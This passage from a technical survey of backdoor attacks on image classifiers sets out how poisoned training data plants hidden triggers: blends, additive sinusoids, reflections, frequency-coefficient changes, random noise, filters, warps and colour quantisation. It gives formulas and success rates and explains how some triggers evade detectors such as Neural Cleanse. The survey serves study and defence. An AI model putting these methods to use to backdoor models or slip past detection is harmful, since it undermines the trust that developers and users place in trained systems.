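so a blend over the whole image can never be further from the average than both the photograph and the key. Unless the key itself is an unusual image, the blend will not be an outlier. Faint glasses cover only part of the face and change it even less.

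When a trigger is weaker in training images than in test images, a paper may use a training image to show how inconspicuous the trigger is but report a success rate for test images with a much stronger trigger. The difference may also help defenders, because inputs to the deployed model may carry a more visible trigger than anything in the training set.

### Adding a fixed signal

An additive trigger, x′ = x + v, adds a fixed signal v to the photograph without dimming it first, as a blend does.

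*Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (Liao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) is an early example. It divides the image into small squares and adds the same constant, such as 10, at the same position in each square. With squares of 2 by 2 pixels, a quarter of all pixels become 10 levels brighter, so the average change is only 2.5 levels. On German traffic signs, with changed labels, the best success rate for this pattern was 88.22%. Clean accuracy fell by up to about 3 percentage points, more than with most of the attacks described so far. The paper also tested a perturbation computed on an existing network. Its success rate mostly exceeded 90%, and it lowered clean accuracy by about one point or less.

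Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, tried a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker adds the signal only to images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. Later authors call their attack SIG. For handwritten digits, the signal is a ramp that becomes gradually brighter from left to right:

v(i, j) = jΔ / m

Here i is the row, j is the column, m is the number of columns and Δ is the strength of the signal. The formula doesn't depend on i, so every row receives the same values. With 28 columns and Δ = 30, the ramp adds about 1 in the first column, 15 in the fourteenth and 30 in the last. A black background pixel in the middle of the image becomes 15, a very dark grey.

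For traffic signs, Barni and colleagues used a sinusoid, which produces faint vertical stripes:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf / m)

The frequency f is the number of complete waves across the image. With 32 columns, f = 6 and Δ = 20, the values added to the first eight columns are roughly 18, 14, −8, −20, −8, 14, 18 and 0. A grey pixel of 120 in the fourth column becomes 100, and one in the seventh becomes 138. The stripes repeat about every five columns. Barni and colleagues describe the stripes as almost invisible.

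The researchers chose a different signal for each dataset because the images differ. The digits have an almost uniform dark background, where a network can easily pick up a gradual change in brightness that people overlook. Traffic sign photographs already contain shadows and gradients, and tests confirmed that a brightness ramp is hard to distinguish from these. A whole-image trigger therefore has to suit the data, unlike a bright patch, which stands out in almost any image.

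### The price of correct labels

When the labels are correct, the network can recognise the target class without the signal. The attacker needs the signal to be sufficient for the network to predict the target label, but not necessary. The network ignores the signal if too few images of the class contain it, but if too many do, it may rely on the signal so heavily that it misclassifies clean images of that class.

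Barni and colleagues added the ramp, at a strength of Δ = 30, to between 20% and 40% of the training images of one digit, the target. They call this share α, but it is not a blend ratio. They then added the ramp to test images of the other nine digits. The table gives the percentage of these images that the network classified as the target digit.

| Target digit | Poisoned share of the target class | Δ = 30 at test time | Δ = 40 | Δ = 60 | Δ = 80 |
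|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 77 | 83 | 91 | 93 |
| 2 | 30% | 71 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| 2 | 40% | 85 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| 4 | 20% | 23 | 27 | 34 | 44 |
| 4 | 30% | 67 | 75 | 86 | 90 |
| 4 | 40% | 69 | 77 | 88 | 92 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 | 35 | 45 | 55 |
| 7 | 30% | 49 | 61 | 77 | 87 |
| 7 | 40% | 70 | 77 | 86 | 90 |
| 9 | 20% | 67 | 75 | 86 | 89 |
| 9 | 30% | 73 | 79 | 88 | 92 |
| 9 | 40% | 91 | 95 | 99 | 99 |

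Clean accuracy stayed above 97% throughout. As with blending, a stronger signal at test time helped the attack in every row. Success fell rapidly below a share of 20%, though the threshold depends on the target digit, and for 4 and 7 even 20% was not enough for a reliable attack. Against the trend, the attack on the digit 2 did slightly worse with 30% than with 20%.

Barni and colleagues conclude that poisoning with correct labels takes an order of magnitude more data than the 1% to 4% that Liao and colleagues needed with changed labels, but the two papers take percentages of different totals. Liao and colleagues' percentages refer to the whole training set. Because Barni and colleagues count only one class out of ten, their 20% of the class is only about 2% of the set. Relative to class size, Liao and colleagues used more poisoned data in one experiment, where they added 6,000 poisoned images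 to a training set with about 4,900 images per class on average.

Keeping the labels correct has drawbacks. The attacker must be able to alter at least a fifth of the images in one class, and when the trigger is equally strong in training and testing, the success rates are mostly well below those of the dirty-label attacks on the same digits in *BadNets*.

The sinusoid was less reliable on traffic signs. Barni and colleagues used 16 kinds of sign, with about 1,000 training images each, and poisoned 20% of the target class. Success rates ranged from 26% to 93%, depending on the target sign and the strength of the signal at test time. These rates overstate the attack's overall success because they are averages over only the seven kinds of sign on which it worked best. Poisoning a larger share of the target class barely raised the success rate.

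The stripes most easily made the network misclassify one speed-limit sign as another. Barni and colleagues attribute this to the attack, but they report no test of how an unpoisoned network classifies striped signs. Speed-limit signs differ only in their digits, so strong stripes in a 32-by-32-pixel image might cause some confusion between them without any backdoor.

They also planted two backdoors in one traffic-sign network, with six waves across the image leading to one target label and three waves to another. At a test strength of 60, the success rates were 90% and 67%, again for the seven most vulnerable kinds of sign. The network had evidently learned something about the spacing of the waves and was not simply reacting to any disturbance.

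### Constant and varying residuals

An additive signal changes the pixel values of every image by the same amount, while the change from an equally faint-looking blend can vary with the original values. For example, if two photographs have values of 40 and 220 at the same point, adding 15 gives 55 and 235, so the residual is 15 in both. Blending in a key value of 200 at a ratio of 0.2 gives 72 and 216, so the residuals are +32 and −4.

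This difference matters less when there are many poisoned images. If x̄ is the average of the clean originals, the average of the poisoned images is x̄ + v for an additive signal v, and (1 − α)x̄ + αk for a blend with pattern k at weight α. In both cases, averaging blurs the individual scenes and preserves the repeated pattern, so a defender who knew which images were poisoned could recover the pattern fairly well.

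The defender doesn't know this, but can average all the images in a class. An attack that keeps the correct labels has to poison a large share of the class, which makes the signal easier to detect in that average. If 40% of the images of a digit contain a ramp of Δ = 30, the class average rises by about 12 levels at the right-hand edge, where handwritten digits are normally black. People can't see the ramp, but a program can easily detect it even in a single image, because the background gets steadily brighter from left to right.

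The Hello Kitty blend would be much harder to find this way. In Chen and colleagues' dataset, 115 poisoned photographs would make up about a fifth of a target class of average size. At a blend ratio of 0.02, they would shift each pixel in the class's average image by about one level at most, far less than the usual difference between two people's average photographs.

### Reflections

A cartoon that shows faintly through a face is suspicious to anyone who notices it. *Reflection Backdoor* (2020) presents an attack, Refool, whose trigger has an innocent explanation. The attack makes a photograph look as if it was taken through a window, with a second scene reflected in the glass.

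A reflection resembles a blend because both show one picture through another. Refool, however, adds the reflected scene to the photograph without dimming the photograph first, much as light reflected from a window adds to the light coming through it. The attack imitates sharp reflections, out-of-focus reflections, and the doubled reflections that thick glass produces.

The most important difference from the triggers described above is that the reflected scene varies from image to image, so the network has to learn what reflections have in common instead of a single key pattern. This makes the attack harder to recognise from repeated pixels, and averaging the poisoned images would blur the reflections along with everything else. The backdoor could also be less precise, since real photographs sometimes contain reflections and might set it off by accident.

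A person who looks through a dataset poisoned by Refool will see correctly labeled photographs, some with reflections. Reflections are much less suspicious than a yellow square, although someone might still wonder why an unusual number of photographs in one class have them.

### Changes to frequency coefficients

The sinusoid is one example of a more general way to build faint signals. Any image can be written as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The weight of each wave is called its frequency coefficient. JPEG compression also represents images this way, and it stores the coefficients of the fine waves less precisely because people hardly notice those waves.

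Suppose that an attacker changes the coefficient of one wave pattern φ by an amount δ and then converts the coefficients back into pixels. The result is

x′ = x + δφ

Changing a single number slightly shifts every pixel that the wave covers. Barni and colleagues' stripes are an example, with one fairly strong wave. The residual δφ is the same for every image, so the trigger is still an additive signal, even though the attacker didn't choose any pixel values directly.

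Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, developed this into an attack called FTrojan, which needs access only to the training data. It uses finer waves than the sinusoid and places them in the image's colour information, to which the eye is less sensitive than to brightness. Fine waves are harder to see, but ordinary smoothing can erase them, while broad waves survive smoothing but become visible if they are strong.

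Wang and colleagues compared FTrojan with three of the triggers described above. The table gives their results for German traffic signs and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Structural similarity measures how alike two images are, and identical images score 1. The last column shows the typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value, calculated from the signal-to-noise ratios that Wang and colleagues report.

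| Trigger | Attack success, traffic signs | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Structural similarity, CIFAR-10 | Typical change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch of 4 by 4 pixels | 84.98% | 94.80% | 0.941 | 16 levels |
| Sinusoid (SIG) | 92.56% | 95.76% | 0.871 | 14 levels |
| Reflection (Refool) | 56.52% | 73.20% | 0.769 | 35 levels |
| Frequency coefficients (FTrojan) | 99.25% | 99.97% | 0.995 | 2 levels |

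The figure for the sinusoid can be checked, because a sinusoid with a strength of 20 has a root-mean-square value of 20/√2, or about 14. FTrojan changed the pixels by only a sixth as much as the sinusoid did and still had the highest success rate. Its poisoning rate was 5%, but 1% was enough for a high success rate on both datasets. Clean accuracy fell by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by about half a point on the traffic signs.

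The ranking calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues were presenting a competing attack and may have tuned it more carefully than the others. Refool's low success rate in particular may understate what it can do, even though they used the original Refool code.

The table also shows that a single measure is a poor guide to stealth. The white patch and the sinusoid produce a similar typical change, but the patch concentrates it in 16 pixels, which change by well over 100 levels each, while the sinusoid spreads it over all 1,024. Refool ranks last on both measures of similarity because a reflection alters the picture substantially, but neither measure can account for the fact that a person may accept the reflection as part of the photograph. Wang and colleagues call measuring stealth an open problem. They consider both the stripes and the reflections generally detectable by eye, and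 their example images support this.

Wang and colleagues found that defences that search for one small, influential region were largely ineffective against FTrojan, because its change covers the whole image. A change that is faint in every pixel can still stand out among the frequency coefficients, and other researchers have built detectors that look for it there.

*SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) confines a frequency-based trigger to one small block of the image, so that different blocks can lead to different target labels. The trigger is as local as a patch but nearly invisible, and its strength varies from image to image. *3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a frequency-based trigger, designed to be inconspicuous in the pixels, the frequency coefficients and the network's internal features at the same time.

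## Random patterns, random noise and random placement

Research on backdoors uses the word "random" for three different kinds of trigger. The attacker may generate a picture of noise once and blend that same picture into every poisoned image, generate new noise for each image, or keep the pattern fixed and put it in a different place each time. If i numbers the poisoned images, the injection functions are:

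Reused noise pattern: x′ᵢ = (1 − α)xᵢ + αk

Fresh noise: x′ᵢ = clip(xᵢ + δᵢ)

Random placement: x′ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) ⊙ xᵢ + mᵢ ⊙ kᵢ

In the last formula, mᵢ and kᵢ are the mask and pattern after the attacker has shifted both to the position chosen for image i.

A network can learn a backdoor only if the poisoned images share something that the clean ones lack. A reused noise pattern meets this condition as well as any other picture, because it is identical in every poisoned image. Random placement changes the pattern's position but leaves its content the same. Noise generated separately for each image has no fixed pixel pattern, so it can work as a trigger only if some other property, such as its texture, stays constant.

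### A noise pattern drawn once

Chen and colleagues compared their Hello Kitty cartoon with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 255, which they generated once and used throughout. On the face-recognition network they trained from scratch, clean accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Blend ratio in training | Poisoned images | Attack success, test ratio 0.1 | Attack success, test ratio 0.2 | Attack success, test ratio 0.5 |
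|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
| 0.1 | 230 | 8.69 | 53.77 | 96.74 |
| 0.1 | 577 | 27.96 | 85.92 | 99.87 |
| 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 115 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| 0.2 | 230 | 5.06 | 74.70 | 99.92 |
| 0.2 | 577 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
| 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

The noise was harder to learn than the cartoon. With 115 poisoned images and a test ratio of 0.2, the cartoon succeeded 83.00% of the time when blended into the training images at a ratio of 0.02. The noise succeeded 53.74% of the time at a training ratio of 0.2, and its success rate exceeded 90% only when the test ratio rose to 0.5. This is probably because a cartoon has outlines and flat areas, which make the network's small filters respond similarly at many neighbouring positions. Noise has no such structure, so the filters' responses tend to cancel out when the network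 combines neighbouring positions.

People notice noise less than the cartoon. At a ratio of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see the cartoon as a watermark on the face, but the noise was still hard to make out. An attacker can therefore use a higher ratio with noise. This advantage applies mainly to the training images, because at the test ratio of 0.5, half of every pixel value comes from the noise.

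Training on stronger noise also made the network less sensitive to weak noise. At a test ratio of 0.1, the networks trained at 0.1 did better than those trained at 0.2 for every number of poisoned images.

On the pretrained VGG-Face network, the order of the two patterns reversed. The noise pattern needed 11 images to reach a success rate of 99.86%, with a ratio of 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test time. The cartoon needed 1,154 images to reach 92.70%, with ratios of 0.05 and 0.2. The ratios differ too much for a fair comparison between the patterns. Comparing the two networks on the noise pattern alone is more informative. At the same ratios of 0.2 and 0.5, the network trained from scratch needed 115 images to reach 97.43%.

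Layers trained only on clean faces may respond to heavy noise in a way that no real face produces, which would make the noise easy for the last layer to distinguish. If so, VGG-Face may have learned to recognise noise in general rather than this particular picture. Chen and colleagues report that wrong keys never worked, but the examples they print are all glasses. A second noise picture, generated the same way, would have been a better test.

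### New noise for every image

Suppose that the attacker adds independent noise with an average of zero to each poisoned image. A filter with weights w then computes

w · x′ᵢ = w · xᵢ + w · δᵢ

The last term would be the same for every poisoned image if the pattern were reused, but fresh noise makes it positive for some images and negative for others, with an average of zero whatever the weights are. So no weighted sum of pixel values is consistently higher for the poisoned images.

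A network can still detect the noise by its texture, because its later layers can respond to the size of a difference regardless of its sign. For example, if the noise takes values between −5 and 5, the difference it adds between two neighbouring pixels averages zero, but the size of that difference averages 3.3 levels. Neighbouring pixels in a clear sky barely differ, so a network can detect the grain by averaging these sizes over the sky. The resulting backdoor would respond to any grainy image, so a photograph taken in poor light might set it off by accident.

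Even this is impossible if the clean images contain the same kind of noise, for instance because the developer routinely adds some to all training images. The poisoned images then have nothing in common that the clean ones lack. A large network might still memorise each poisoned image together with its false label, but a new image with new noise would get its usual label.

One of Chen and colleagues' attacks looks like a counterexample because it uses fresh noise and worked every time. The key k is a single photograph of a face, and the attacker generates variations of it:

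x′ = clip(k + δ), with every value of δ between −5 and 5

Chen and colleagues made five such copies, labelled them with another person's name and added them to the training set. They then tested the network on the original photograph and 20 new noisy copies. The success rate was 100% in all ten runs of the experiment, and the network's confidence was very high. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Five copies were also enough on VGG-Face.

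Here the network has learned the photograph rather than the noise. Two noisy copies typically differ by about 4 levels per pixel value, while photographs of two different people usually differ by far more. Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the poisoned images and the test images coming from the same distribution, so a network that fits the poisoned images will also classify the test images as the attacker intended. The attack never succeeded when they used a different photograph as a wrong key.

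The noise was meant to imitate the variation between cameras, but it does so only weakly. A second photograph of the same person would differ in pose, lighting and expression, and noisy copies of one picture can't show whether that second photograph would work. The attack also leaves five nearly identical images under one name. A search for near-duplicates might find them, although many clean images in this dataset are nearly identical too because they are video frames.

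### A fixed pattern in a changing place

Several experiments show that a patch learned in one corner may not work elsewhere, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) treats a trigger's location and appearance as separate characteristics and finds that success depends on both. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) makes the same distinction and reports that moving a 3-by-3-pixel square by two or three pixels at test time cut the success rate from 100% to below 50%.

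*Revealing Perceptible Backdoors, without the Training Set* (2019) describes a similar test in which a picture of a butterfly was always in the bottom-left corner of the poisoned training images. When the butterfly was in that corner of the test images, 99.7% of them received the target label. In three groups of test images with the butterfly elsewhere, 4.1%, 14.4% and 47.8% received the target label.

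The filters may respond to the pattern anywhere, but later layers can weight positions differently, and nothing in the training data discourages this if the trigger never moves. In a 2023 evaluation of image triggers, Abad and colleagues also found that the attack's success varied with the trigger's position, and they concluded that networks sometimes use a feature's absolute location.

An attacker can largely remove this dependence by varying the trigger's position during training. *Explainability Matters* (2021) reports success rates of at least 96.3% on chest radiographs with a small black trigger, whether it was fixed at the centre or placed at random.

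Random placement even helped the attacker in contrastive learning, the kind of training that CLIP uses. Carlini and Terzis compared fixed and random placement in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). Adding more poisoned images improved the attack only marginally when the patch was always in the upper-left corner, but made it far more effective when the patch was placed randomly. With random placement in training, the attack worked equally well when the patch was in a random place at test time.

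### The 2020 comparison of four triggers

For ordinary classifiers, random placement has a cost, which Truong and colleagues measured in their systematic evaluation. They compared four triggers:

- a black square of 22 by 22 pixels in a fixed position
- the same square in a random position
- a sine wave across the whole image, with a blend ratio of 0.1
- a low-variance pattern over the whole image, with a blend ratio of 0.5

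To make the low-variance pattern, Truong and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most and least. They took a picture from outside the training set and kept only the part that lies along the directions in which the training images vary little. Photographs tend to vary least in their finest detail, so the pattern tends to look like faint noise, although the attacker computes it and reuses it in every image.

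The researchers started from three networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further on poisoned data. The poisoned images made up 10% of the target class. The table gives attack success in percent, averaged over all possible target classes.

| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine wave | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet50 | 75 | 64 | 24 | 26 |
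| Flowers, NasNet | 65 | 58 | 18 | 6 |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 74 | 61 | 90 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74 | 53 | 63 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67 | 43 | 79 | 16 |

The random square did worse than the fixed one in all six cases, by 7 to 24 percentage points. Truong and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate on NasNet for one target class, the CIFAR-10 trucks. The sine wave was very effective with only 2% of the class poisoned. The random square needed the most poisoning of the four triggers and was only moderately successful at rates the researchers call impractically high.

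The low-variance pattern had the lowest success rate in five of the six cases. NasNet's rate of 6% is about what ordinary misclassification would produce, so the network had probably learned no backdoor from the pattern. This is surprising given later theory. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) concludes that, among triggers of equal strength, the best one changes images in the direction in which the density of clean data falls most steeply. A low-variance direction seems to fit that description, but the four triggers here were not equally strong. Networks trained on ImageNet may also lack filters that respond to such fine detail.

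Another experiment by Truong and colleagues supports the idea that a network learns whatever the poisoned images have in common. They kept the number of poisoned images the same but took them either from one class or from all the classes other than the target. Using all the other classes worked better in every case. For example, the sine wave's success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 58% to 97% with ResNet50 and from 27% to 73% with NasNet. The network may associate the target label partly with cats if all the poisoned images show cats, but the trigger is the only feature the images share if they show many different things.

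Clean accuracy was nearly the same for every trigger, so checking it would not have revealed any of them. Further training on a smaller set of clean images reduced the success rate of these backdoors to below 10% for every combination except the two squares on NasNet with flowers, where it was 18% for the fixed square and 14% for the random one. Whole-image triggers with higher blend ratios sometimes survived this retraining. Changing the loss, which affected how the network arranges the classes internally, lowered the fixed square's average success rate on flowers from 82% to 51% without any retraining.

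### Fresh noise inside a patch

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) describe the Random Backdoor in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. It draws a new square patch of noise for every input and places it at one of four positions. In tests on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10, its success rate was always 100%. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by less than two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the other two.

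No pixel values repeat from one patch to the next, so the network must have learned properties that stay constant. The patches all have the same size and harsh texture, and they appear in only a few places. In a second experiment, Salem and colleagues gave each label its own region of the image and drew the noise in the same way for all of them. Only the position indicated which label the attacker wanted, and the attack still succeeded approximately 100% of the time for all labels.

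Allowing too many trigger positions can weaken an attack. In a related attack from the same paper, a trained network generates the patches. Its success rate was the same with 8 and 16 possible positions, but performance dropped sharply on both clean and triggered images when patches could appear in any position. A fixed black trigger had worked anywhere on a radiograph, so the difficulty may come from varying content and position together. The generated-patch attack also had to produce a different label for each kind of patch, which makes the task harder.

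These results may overstate what data poisoning can achieve. In their main experiments, Salem and colleagues controlled the training and could add new patches in every pass over the data. They argue that the Random Backdoor needs only poisoned data, but they report poisoning-only results only for their attacks with generated patches, on handwritten digits. Those attacks succeeded 100% of the time with a poisoning rate of about 10%, which is high compared with the rates typical for fixed triggers.

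Evidence from outside image classification also suggests that variable triggers are harder to learn. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) studies models that describe program code in words. At the same poisoning rate, fixed triggers usually worked best, followed by triggers generated from a grammar and then triggers written by a language model.

### What randomness hides from a defender

Random placement mainly stops the trigger from appearing in the same place in every poisoned image. Suppose that 10% of the images in a class contain a black square of 22 by 22 pixels, and that the pixels it covers had an average value of 120. In a fixed position, the square darkens that part of the class's average image by 12 levels. In a random position within an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers any given pixel near the middle only about 1.2% of the time, so the average there darkens by about 0.14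 levels. A defender looking at the average image would be unlikely to notice such a small change. But the same block of 484 black pixels still appears in each poisoned image, so a program that compares blocks at any position could find it.

Fresh noise also removes the repeated block, but it leaves the texture. If every value in a patch is a random number between 0 and 255, neighbouring values differ by 85 levels on average, far more than in most parts of a photograph. A defender can measure this without knowing the exact pattern, which is one argument for training detectors on images with random manipulations. A defender can also weaken the texture by blurring the image. When Salem and colleagues halved the resolution of CIFAR-10 images and then restored the original size, the success rates of the two attacks they tested fell to 57% and 67%, but accuracy on clean images fell by more than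 15 percentage points.

Randomness also makes a captured input less useful to a defender. Salem and colleagues point out that a defender who obtains one image with a fixed trigger can extract the pattern and use it to retrain the model. A captured noise patch is only one of countless possible patches, but a defender who guesses the rule that generates them can make as many as needed.

Two methods of inspecting trained models, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified all of Salem and colleagues' backdoored models as clean. The researchers attribute this partly to the changing triggers and partly to their use of a backdoor for every label, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. A third method, MNTD, uses classifiers trained on clean and backdoored models. The model with the Random Backdoor was recognised by 98% of its 50 classifiers.

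The variety can even help a defender who searches for a trigger, because the defender needs to find only one that works. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search over the position, size and content of possible patches. This search detected models backdoored with Salem and colleagues' generated patches, however many different triggers each model contained. The other detection methods in the comparison tended to do better as the number of triggers increased, which Popovic and colleagues attribute to the larger footprint that many triggers leave in a model.

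## Filters, warps and other whole-image transformations

Most of the triggers described so far put something into the image, such as a square, a cartoon or a patch of noise. Filters, warps and similar triggers transform the whole image, x′ = F(x), so the change, x′ − x, depends on what the image shows. A black-and-white filter, for example, changes a photograph of a parrot much more than one of a zebra. Since no fixed pattern repeats, the network has to learn a property that F gives every image, such as an unusual balance of colours or a lack of fine detail.

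Some clean images already look as if the trigger filter had been applied. If a photograph was black and white from the start, neither a person nor the network can distinguish it by its pixels from one that an attacker filtered. This problem hardly arises with patches, because a yellow square in a fixed corner rarely appears by chance.

### One pixel through a colour filter

A photo filter often combines three operations. A tone curve maps each pixel value to a new one, separately for red, green and blue. A colour matrix then mixes the three channels, and a vignette darkens the image towards its corners.

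The following filter is invented and simpler than a real one. Its tone curves are straight lines:

- red becomes 1.2R − 20
- green doesn't change
- blue becomes 0.8B + 40

The colour matrix then computes each new channel as a weighted sum of the results:

- R′ = 0.9R + 0.1G
- G′ = 0.1R + 0.8G + 0.1B
- B′ = 0.2G + 0.8B

Finally, the vignette multiplies all three values by 1 in the centre of the image and by 0.5 in the corners. The table shows the values of a brown pixel and a blue pixel at each step, in the order red, green, blue.

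| Step | Brown pixel, centre | Brown pixel, corner | Blue pixel, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150, 100, 50 | 150, 100, 50 | 100, 150, 200 |
| After the tone curves | 160, 100, 80 | 160, 100, 80 | 100, 150, 200 |
| After the colour matrix | 154, 104, 84 | 154, 104, 84 | 105, 150, 190 |
| After the vignette | 154, 104, 84 | 77, 52, 42 | 105, 150, 190 |
| Residual | +4, +4, +34 | −73, −48, −8 | +5, 0, −10 |

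In the centre, the filter raises the blue value of the brown pixel by 34 and lowers that of the blue pixel by 10. Because the change depends on a pixel's original colour, averaging the residuals of many filtered photographs would not reveal one hidden picture. But the blue tone curve never gives a value below 40, so after the colour matrix no blue value in the centre of any filtered image is below 32. Shadows that were black now have a bluish haze, which a network can learn to recognise.

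This filter is described by 12 numbers, nine weights and three offsets, apart from the vignette and the clipping of values outside 0 to 255. The same is roughly true of some real filters. *BEAGLE* (2023) notes that a linear function can model Nashville, an Instagram filter. A defender who searches for a filter of this form has only a few numbers to find, even though the filter changes nearly every pixel.

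### The first filter triggers

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) presented Artificial Brain Stimulation, a method for checking whether a trained model contains a backdoor. They tested it on patches, faint perturbations and two Instagram filters. The Nashville filter makes an image yellowish and increases its contrast, in the style of 1980s fashion photographs. The Gotham filter turns it black and white, with high contrast and a bluish undertone. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had studied filter triggers before.

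For each combination of filter and network on the two smaller datasets, they trained three models, with poisoning rates of 1%, 9% and 50%, and averaged the results. Success rates were between 99.7% and 100% on CIFAR-10 and between 98.7% and 99.8% on German traffic signs. If three models average 98.7%, none can be below about 96%, so a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for a reliable backdoor. Clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 but fell by up to 4.6 points on the traffic signs.

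On the much larger ImageNet dataset, attacks using the Nashville filter succeeded 93.8% of the time and those using the Gotham filter 98.3%. Liu, Lee and colleagues used a looser measure of success here, counting an attack as successful if the target label was among the model's five most likely labels.

Even with the full training set, Neural Cleanse, which searches for small triggers, detected only 17% to 33% of the models with filter triggers, compared with 60% to 78% of those with patches or perturbations. According to *TOP* (2021), filters change an image by a large amount by any measure, so a search restricted to small changes will miss them. Searching over small convolution filters, which recompute each pixel from its neighbours, significantly improved detection of models with Instagram triggers.

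Other researchers had less success with Gotham as a trigger. In *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020), the filter succeeded 90.26% of the time on German traffic signs, while a white box reached 97.40% in a different network. *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a different kind of attack, in which the attacker replaces part of a finished model with a small network meant to recognise the trigger. This network could not separate clean images from Gotham images very well. Many clean photographs are also fairly grey or high in contrast, and a small network may lack the capacity to learn the finer differences.

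### Polygons and filters in TrojAI

Filters soon became part of a large public test of backdoor detectors. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find ways to detect backdoors, which it calls trojans, in finished models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hosted the public leaderboard. Shiqing Ma and Xiangyu Zhang, who had worked on Artificial Brain Stimulation, took part.

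*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, reports that the test team trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The total includes 6,790 image classifiers. For the early rounds, the team placed an object such as a traffic sign in front of a street scene, added a coloured polygon to the sign or the background, and changed the label.

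Some polygons worked on images of every class, while others worked only on one class, only in a certain position or only in a certain colour. For instance, a red polygon might trigger the backdoor while a blue one had no effect. To teach the models these conditions, the team often also put polygons on images where they should do nothing and kept those images' correct labels. A model could contain up to four triggers. Later polygons also had a texture, which made them harder to reconstruct. When the programme moved to object detection, the team could make a model overlook one zebra with a polygon on it and still find all the others in the picture.

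Reese and colleagues describe filters, which they call "instagram-triggers", as extending the colour condition from a polygon to the whole image. Their example is a sepia tone. Many detectors, including saliency-based ones, look for a compact patch that drastically changes the model's output, and a filter has no such patch.

According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition. That judgement covers the whole programme, including text models, so it doesn't show that inversion works equally well on polygons and filters. They also found that nobody could reliably remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance.

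### Warping

A filter recolours pixels, whereas a warp moves them. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, chose warps because people notice added stripes, patches or reflections easily but are poor at noticing small geometric changes. Their method first creates a warping field, which specifies a small shift for every pixel:

1. The attacker lays a coarse grid of control points over the image, 4 by 4 in the main experiments, and draws a random shift for each point.
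2. The attacker scales the shifts so that their average size is half a pixel in each direction.
3. Interpolation between the control points gives every pixel a shift that varies smoothly across the image.
4. Clipping keeps the shifts from reaching beyond the edge of the image.

The attacker creates this field once and uses it for all images. Each pixel of the warped image takes its value from the shifted position in the original. If that position lies between pixels, the value is a weighted average. For example, if a pixel with a value of 200 lies next to a background pixel with a value of 100, a shift of 0.3 pixels towards the background gives 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170.

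With 10% of the training images poisoned, the attack success rate was at least 98.78% on all four datasets. Eight random fields worked about equally well on CIFAR-10. Success dropped when the shifts were too small, because the poisoned images then looked almost the same as clean ones and the network treated them as a few mislabeled images.

Nguyen and Tran also found that networks trained in the ordinary way learned pixel-level traces of the processing rather than the warp itself. The researchers therefore added images with other random warps and correct labels to the training data, which made the network respond only to the chosen warp. This also made the backdoor harder for existing detectors to find, and *BEAGLE* reports that none of the three scanners it examined could handle a WaNet model.

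The warp still worked as a trigger after the images were photographed. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and took pictures of them with a phone. The network classified 98% of the clean images correctly and gave 96% of the warped ones the target label. The attacker still has to warp the image digitally before displaying it, so this physical attack differs from one in which someone wears a pair of sunglasses.

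### Fewer colour levels

Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, reduce the number of colour levels. An ordinary image uses 8 bits for each channel of each pixel, which allows 256 levels. With d bits there are only 2ᵈ levels, and quantisation moves each value to the nearest one:

T(x) = 255 × round(x(2ᵈ − 1) / 255) / (2ᵈ − 1)

By default, the attack uses 5 bits, or 32 levels, which are about 8.2 apart. A value of 103 lies between the levels 98.7 and 106.9 and becomes 106.9, which is slightly closer. Rounding alone therefore changes a value by at most about 4.

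Quantisation can turn a smooth sky into visible bands, because large areas round to the same level. Dithering prevents this by passing each rounding error to neighbouring pixels. If every value in an area is 103, the first pixel rounds to 106.9, which is 3.9 too bright. The common Floyd-Steinberg method subtracts 7/16 of this error from the next pixel, which falls from 103 to 101.3 and then rounds to 98.7. The rest of the error goes to pixels in the next row. The area becomes a fine mixture of two levels that average close to 103, so it looks the same as before from a distance.

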